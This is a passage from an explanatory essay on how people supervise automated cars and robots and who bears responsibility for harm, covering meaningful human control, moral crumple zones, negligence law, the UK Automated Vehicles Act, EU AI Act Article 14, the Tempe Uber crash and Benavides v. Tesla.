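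The robot should also compare how long it has to act with how long people take to answer. In an example from Google DeepMind, its model analyses a video of a child near an electrical socket and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. Drivers in the simulator study of spoken suggestions took an average of 3.5 seconds just to decide, even though they were already paying attention. A robot that expects harm within a few seconds should enter a safe state before asking. Robots also need a safe state to enter when nobody answers, since even a willing assistant may have a backlog.

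A useful request also makes clear what the person is deciding. KnowNo turns the remaining candidates into a question in ordinary language, so the owner learns that the choice is between a plastic bowl and a metal one. An uncertainty score from a vision-language-action model indicates only that something may be wrong, and the person has to look at the camera images to work out what it is. Before a cut, a useful request to a surgeon would show both structures from more than one angle, identify the one the robot is about to cut, and explain why the robot is uncertain.

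The robot's question should include what the robot will do with the answer, which the question to the Waymo assistant in Austin did not. A person asked "Which bowl?" may name the nearer one, but "May I heat the metal bowl?" draws attention to the danger.

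## Who answers for harm the supervisor could not prevent?

A driver can be legally responsible for a lane change that the car started and the driver had too little time to stop. UN Regulation 171 lets some cars change lanes after giving notice, and the person at the wheel remains the driver throughout. Suppose the driver reads the notice, checks the mirror and sees a clear lane. As the car starts to move over, a motorcycle that the car's sensors have missed comes out from behind a van. The car may cross the lane marking about a second later, sooner than most drivers can take over, so even this attentive driver has almost no chance of preventing the crash.

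### The case for keeping a person answerable

In debates about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" is the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to turn this principle into requirements that engineers can design for, including in cars. Its aim is to avoid a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm, no human meets the conditions for blame, and victims have nobody to turn to.

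Putting a person in the loop does not by itself close the responsibility gap. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on helps cause the outcome but may have no useful information or real alternative. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming a person who lacked these is unfair and may not hold up in court.

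Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds people responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to act on it, so the process doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines. People then remain responsible for decisions they hand to a machine, as long as the whole arrangement meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

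Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts behind them. Whether it does depends on how it would have behaved if those facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its photographs, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car with a good record of lane changes could have the same weakness if it relied on something that usually accompanies a clear lane.

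The reasons a car must track can come from designers or lawmakers as well as the driver, so a car can meet the tracking condition while nobody touches the controls. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* bases control mainly on how closely a car's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on who operates it. This leaves open whose reasons count when they conflict, for example when a driver in a hurry wants to pull out and the driver behind would have to brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whether a particular system meets the condition.

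Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver can't control the car properly when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to their choice to drink, knowing they would drive. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person is responsible instead.

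An aircraft pilot should check before take-off that the equipment will allow them to do their duty, but has to trust the engineers and mechanics for much of it. If the pilot later can't act properly through no fault of their own, the engineers and mechanics may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make it possible for users to carry out such checks.

### A confirmed lane change and one authorised in advance

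Suppose a car prompts its driver to confirm an overtaking manoeuvre while a motorcycle is approaching from behind. If the driver sees the motorcycle and refuses, the car's behaviour follows a human reason, the rider's safety. A driver who confirms out of habit would have done so with or without the motorcycle, so the confirmation contributes nothing to tracking. The car may still stay in its lane because engineers programmed it not to enter an occupied one.

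Under advance authorisation, the driver gives only a general instruction, such as to pass slower vehicles. The car can respond to the reasons its engineers anticipated and to any the driver can express by cancelling. A driver who notices a motorcyclist wobbling has a reason that no menu setting covers. The driver can act on it with ten seconds to cancel, but probably not with one. Two cars with the same cancel button can therefore differ greatly in how well they track the driver's reasons.

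Responsibility for a confirmed lane change usually traces back to the driver, provided the driver understands what the confirmation is for. A driver who knows that the rear sensors may reach only 50 metres understands why checking the mirror still matters. If the driver believes the car can detect everything behind it, the people with the necessary understanding are the engineers who knew the sensors' range and designed the prompt.

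When a driver authorises lane changes in advance, more people could be responsible for the harm. An owner may have switched off confirmation months ago and then lent the car to a friend who doesn't know. The manufacturer chose how much notice to give, and an approval authority may have accepted that choice. At least one of these people probably understood the risk, which is enough for the tracing condition, but that person may not be the driver.

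Tracing also distinguishes between two drivers who fail to stop the same bad lane change. One authorised lane changes and then started watching a film, and like the drunk driver, made it impossible to respond through an earlier choice. The other was watching the road, had one second to react, and had made no such choice.

A manufacturer could argue that the attentive driver accepted the risk by switching the function on. That argument would have some merit if the manufacturer had warned drivers that they would be unable to stop some lane changes. But such a warning would amount to admitting that the system is not controllable, which Regulation 171 requires it to be.

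### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people close to an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

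One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on those errors and paid less attention to how automation had shaped both the pilots' skills and the situation they had to take over.

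Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, makes a related criticism of the rules that require supervisors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors. Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

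Green studied government decisions, such as those about benefits and bail, so his evidence doesn't directly cover moving machines. His argument still applies fairly well, because someone supervising a car has less time to act than someone reviewing a case file. Chiodo and colleagues likewise warn that a human in the loop can become a scapegoat.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin applies Elish's idea to the Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Htin calls the safety operator a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for the automation's failure. Htin also argues that a regulator who requires people to do a task they can't do reliably is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

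Tempe is an imperfect example because an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake, unlike a driver with one second's notice. The case supports the weaker claim that the operator's fault drew attention away from the company's.

### Better conditions for the supervisor

Poor supervision can also be a reason to improve the conditions the supervisor works under. If Uber had removed the operator from its test car, the pedestrian would have lost her last chance of protection. A second crew member or an attention alarm would have improved that chance.

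Htin proposes to use negligence law for this purpose, starting from a formula that American courts often rely on. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a gaze-tracking camera costs 50 per car and lowers the chance of a crash costing 10,000,000 by 2 in 100,000 over the car's life. The camera prevents an expected loss of 200, so a manufacturer that leaves it out is negligent under the formula. Adding a sentence to the manual that tells drivers to stay alert costs almost nothing, but it would prevent very few crashes if the car gives drivers one second to react.

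Under Htin's proposal, a company would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the role around human abilities. The company would also have to train people for failures. Htin's example is the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, in which the crew did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned. A developer would be presumed negligent after an unexplained accident unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both the company and the developer would have to report failures, so that a fault found in one place would count as a foreseeable risk everywhere.

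The weak part of this proposal is the protection for developers who follow a standard. A company can complete all the paperwork and still sell a car whose drivers can't stop a bad lane change. Green's demand for evidence that the oversight works would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

Better conditions also can't make every supervisory role workable. Training may shorten a driver's reaction by a second, but nobody can learn to assess traffic and cancel a manoeuvre in half a second. Htin similarly argues that when doctors use an AI tool because it detects patterns people can't see, they can't verify its results by looking. In these cases, responsibility has to rest with those who decided to rely on the machine.

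### Assisted driving and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

At level 2, the law generally treats the person at the wheel as the driver, even when the car started the manoeuvre. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), this was believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using partial automation. The manufacturer may still have to pay damages for a defective product, but that is separate from whether the driver committed an offence.

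The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives. The company responsible for the driving, known as the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator instead and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

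The Act is based on *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a law reform report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The two commissions recommended that the user-in-charge stay responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts. The user-in-charge must also be fit and qualified to drive, because the car may issue a transition demand. Someone who fails to take over within the time allowed becomes answerable as a driver again.

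Countries differ on whether the user must take over without a transition demand. German law requires the user to do so when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission decided against any duty to respond to events unless the car issues a transition demand. Their rule fits the evidence on attention better, since a person who may legally look away can't be relied on to notice even obvious problems. They also recommended a specific defence for a person who takes over and then commits an offence because of a problem the system had already created.

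Under these rules, the driver of a level 2 car that makes a bad lane change could face prosecution, while the user-in-charge of an authorised self-driving car that makes the same lane change could not. The British approach therefore does not change the hardest case, in which a level 2 driver has too little time to react. It does address one cause by making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that misleads people into thinking they needn't monitor the car.

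Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car in Britain compensates an injured person first and can then claim from the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who made the mistake. The government said in 2025 that it planned to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until it authorises a car under that Act, no driver can claim the immunity.

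### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 concerns the supervisor's working conditions. It requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
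- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

A separate article, Article 26, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes the overseer financially or criminally liable for an accident.

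Baum and Laux point out that lawyers often equate human oversight with a human presence in the decision chain. They instead read Article 14 as requiring someone outside the chain who can actually correct it. On that reading, a company wouldn't comply merely by adding a button that someone has to press before each action.

Article 14 covers fewer moving machines than its wording suggests. It applies directly to a surgical robot that counts as a medical device and needs an independent assessment because of its AI. It doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, which have their own approval laws, so a level 2 driver in Europe gets no direct protection from it. However, the European Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adds rules under those laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI put machinery, including industrial robots, in a similar position in July 2026.

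The Omnibus also postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive will matter sooner to people injured by a machine. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

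### The Tempe operator's plea

Only the safety operator was convicted over the Tempe crash. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to the attorney of a neighbouring county, Sheila Polk. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons.

Polk returned the question of the operator's guilt to the local office. She thought the video probably did not show the collision accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when, given the car's speed and the lighting.

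Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a work phone on which Uber employees exchanged messages.

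Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," he said. The prosecutor answered that the operator's only job was to watch the road.

Because of the plea, no jury decided how far Uber's choices reduced the operator's guilt. Criminal law would have handled that question awkwardly anyway, since a jury can't find someone partly guilty of an offence. The company's fault could lower the operator's sentence, but the company itself could be punished only if someone prosecuted it too.

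### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault, as a Florida jury did in August 2025 over a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. A driver using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

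The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because it operated on a road for which it was unsuitable, it monitored the driver only through the steering wheel, and its emergency braking did not respond to objects outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

Tesla (2025) replied in a motion after the trial that the driver alone had caused the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that its car met industry standards and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision.

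The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It partly blamed Tesla's system because it let the driver take his eyes off the road and did not warn him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million (Reuters (2025)). The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he did not have to pay his share of the award. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune (2025)).

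Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla would have to pay, which is why much of the later dispute is about them. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times its own share of the compensation, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that share. The table shows what Tesla would have to pay under each outcome.

| Result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
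|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.8m | $170.4m |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.2m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | None | $42.6m |

Tesla's argument about the cap also depends on the division of fault, because it works only if the cap is calculated without the driver's share. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the award.

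In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, filed a brief supporting Tesla. The foundation argues that a company that followed industry standards and tried to reduce misuse can't deserve punishment when a jury has put most of the blame on someone else. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case.

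The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

If the verdict stands, it will weaken manufacturers' defence that a careless driver is solely to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the verdict a warning that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. But this driver could have prevented the crash by looking at the road, so the verdict doesn't settle how a court would treat a careful supervisor who ran out of time.

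### Information, authority, competence and time

Whether it is fair to hold a supervisor responsible for harm depends on the means they had to prevent it. Baum and Laux state that overseers need the capacities, information and authority to do their job effectively. When the machine is moving, they also need time to react, because even a trained driver with a clear view and a working cancel button can't prevent a collision half a second away.

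If a supervisor lacks the time, information, competence or authority to prevent harm, responsibility should move to whoever could have supplied what was missing. A manufacturer whose vehicle gives one second's notice of a lane change should answer for the lack of time. If a remote assistant sees only a blurred picture of a school bus, the company that built the tool should answer for the lack of information. An employer that puts an untrained worker in charge of a robot should answer for the lack of competence. An employer that punishes workers for stopping the line has taken away much of their authority, even if the stop button works.

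People who give up their own ability to prevent harm remain responsible for it, as a drunk driver does. A driver who authorises the car to change lanes and then starts a film had enough time to intervene but didn't use it. The manufacturer may share responsibility if it foresaw that drivers might watch films and did nothing to detect this.

The analysis Polk requested in Tempe would be a sensible starting point for such cases. For a lane change that the car started, investigators would establish when the car gave notice, what the driver could see from the seat at each moment, and when it became too late to cancel. They would then compare the time the driver had to cancel with the time attentive drivers need in tests. If most attentive drivers would also have failed, investigators should turn to the people who chose the notice period and those who approved it.
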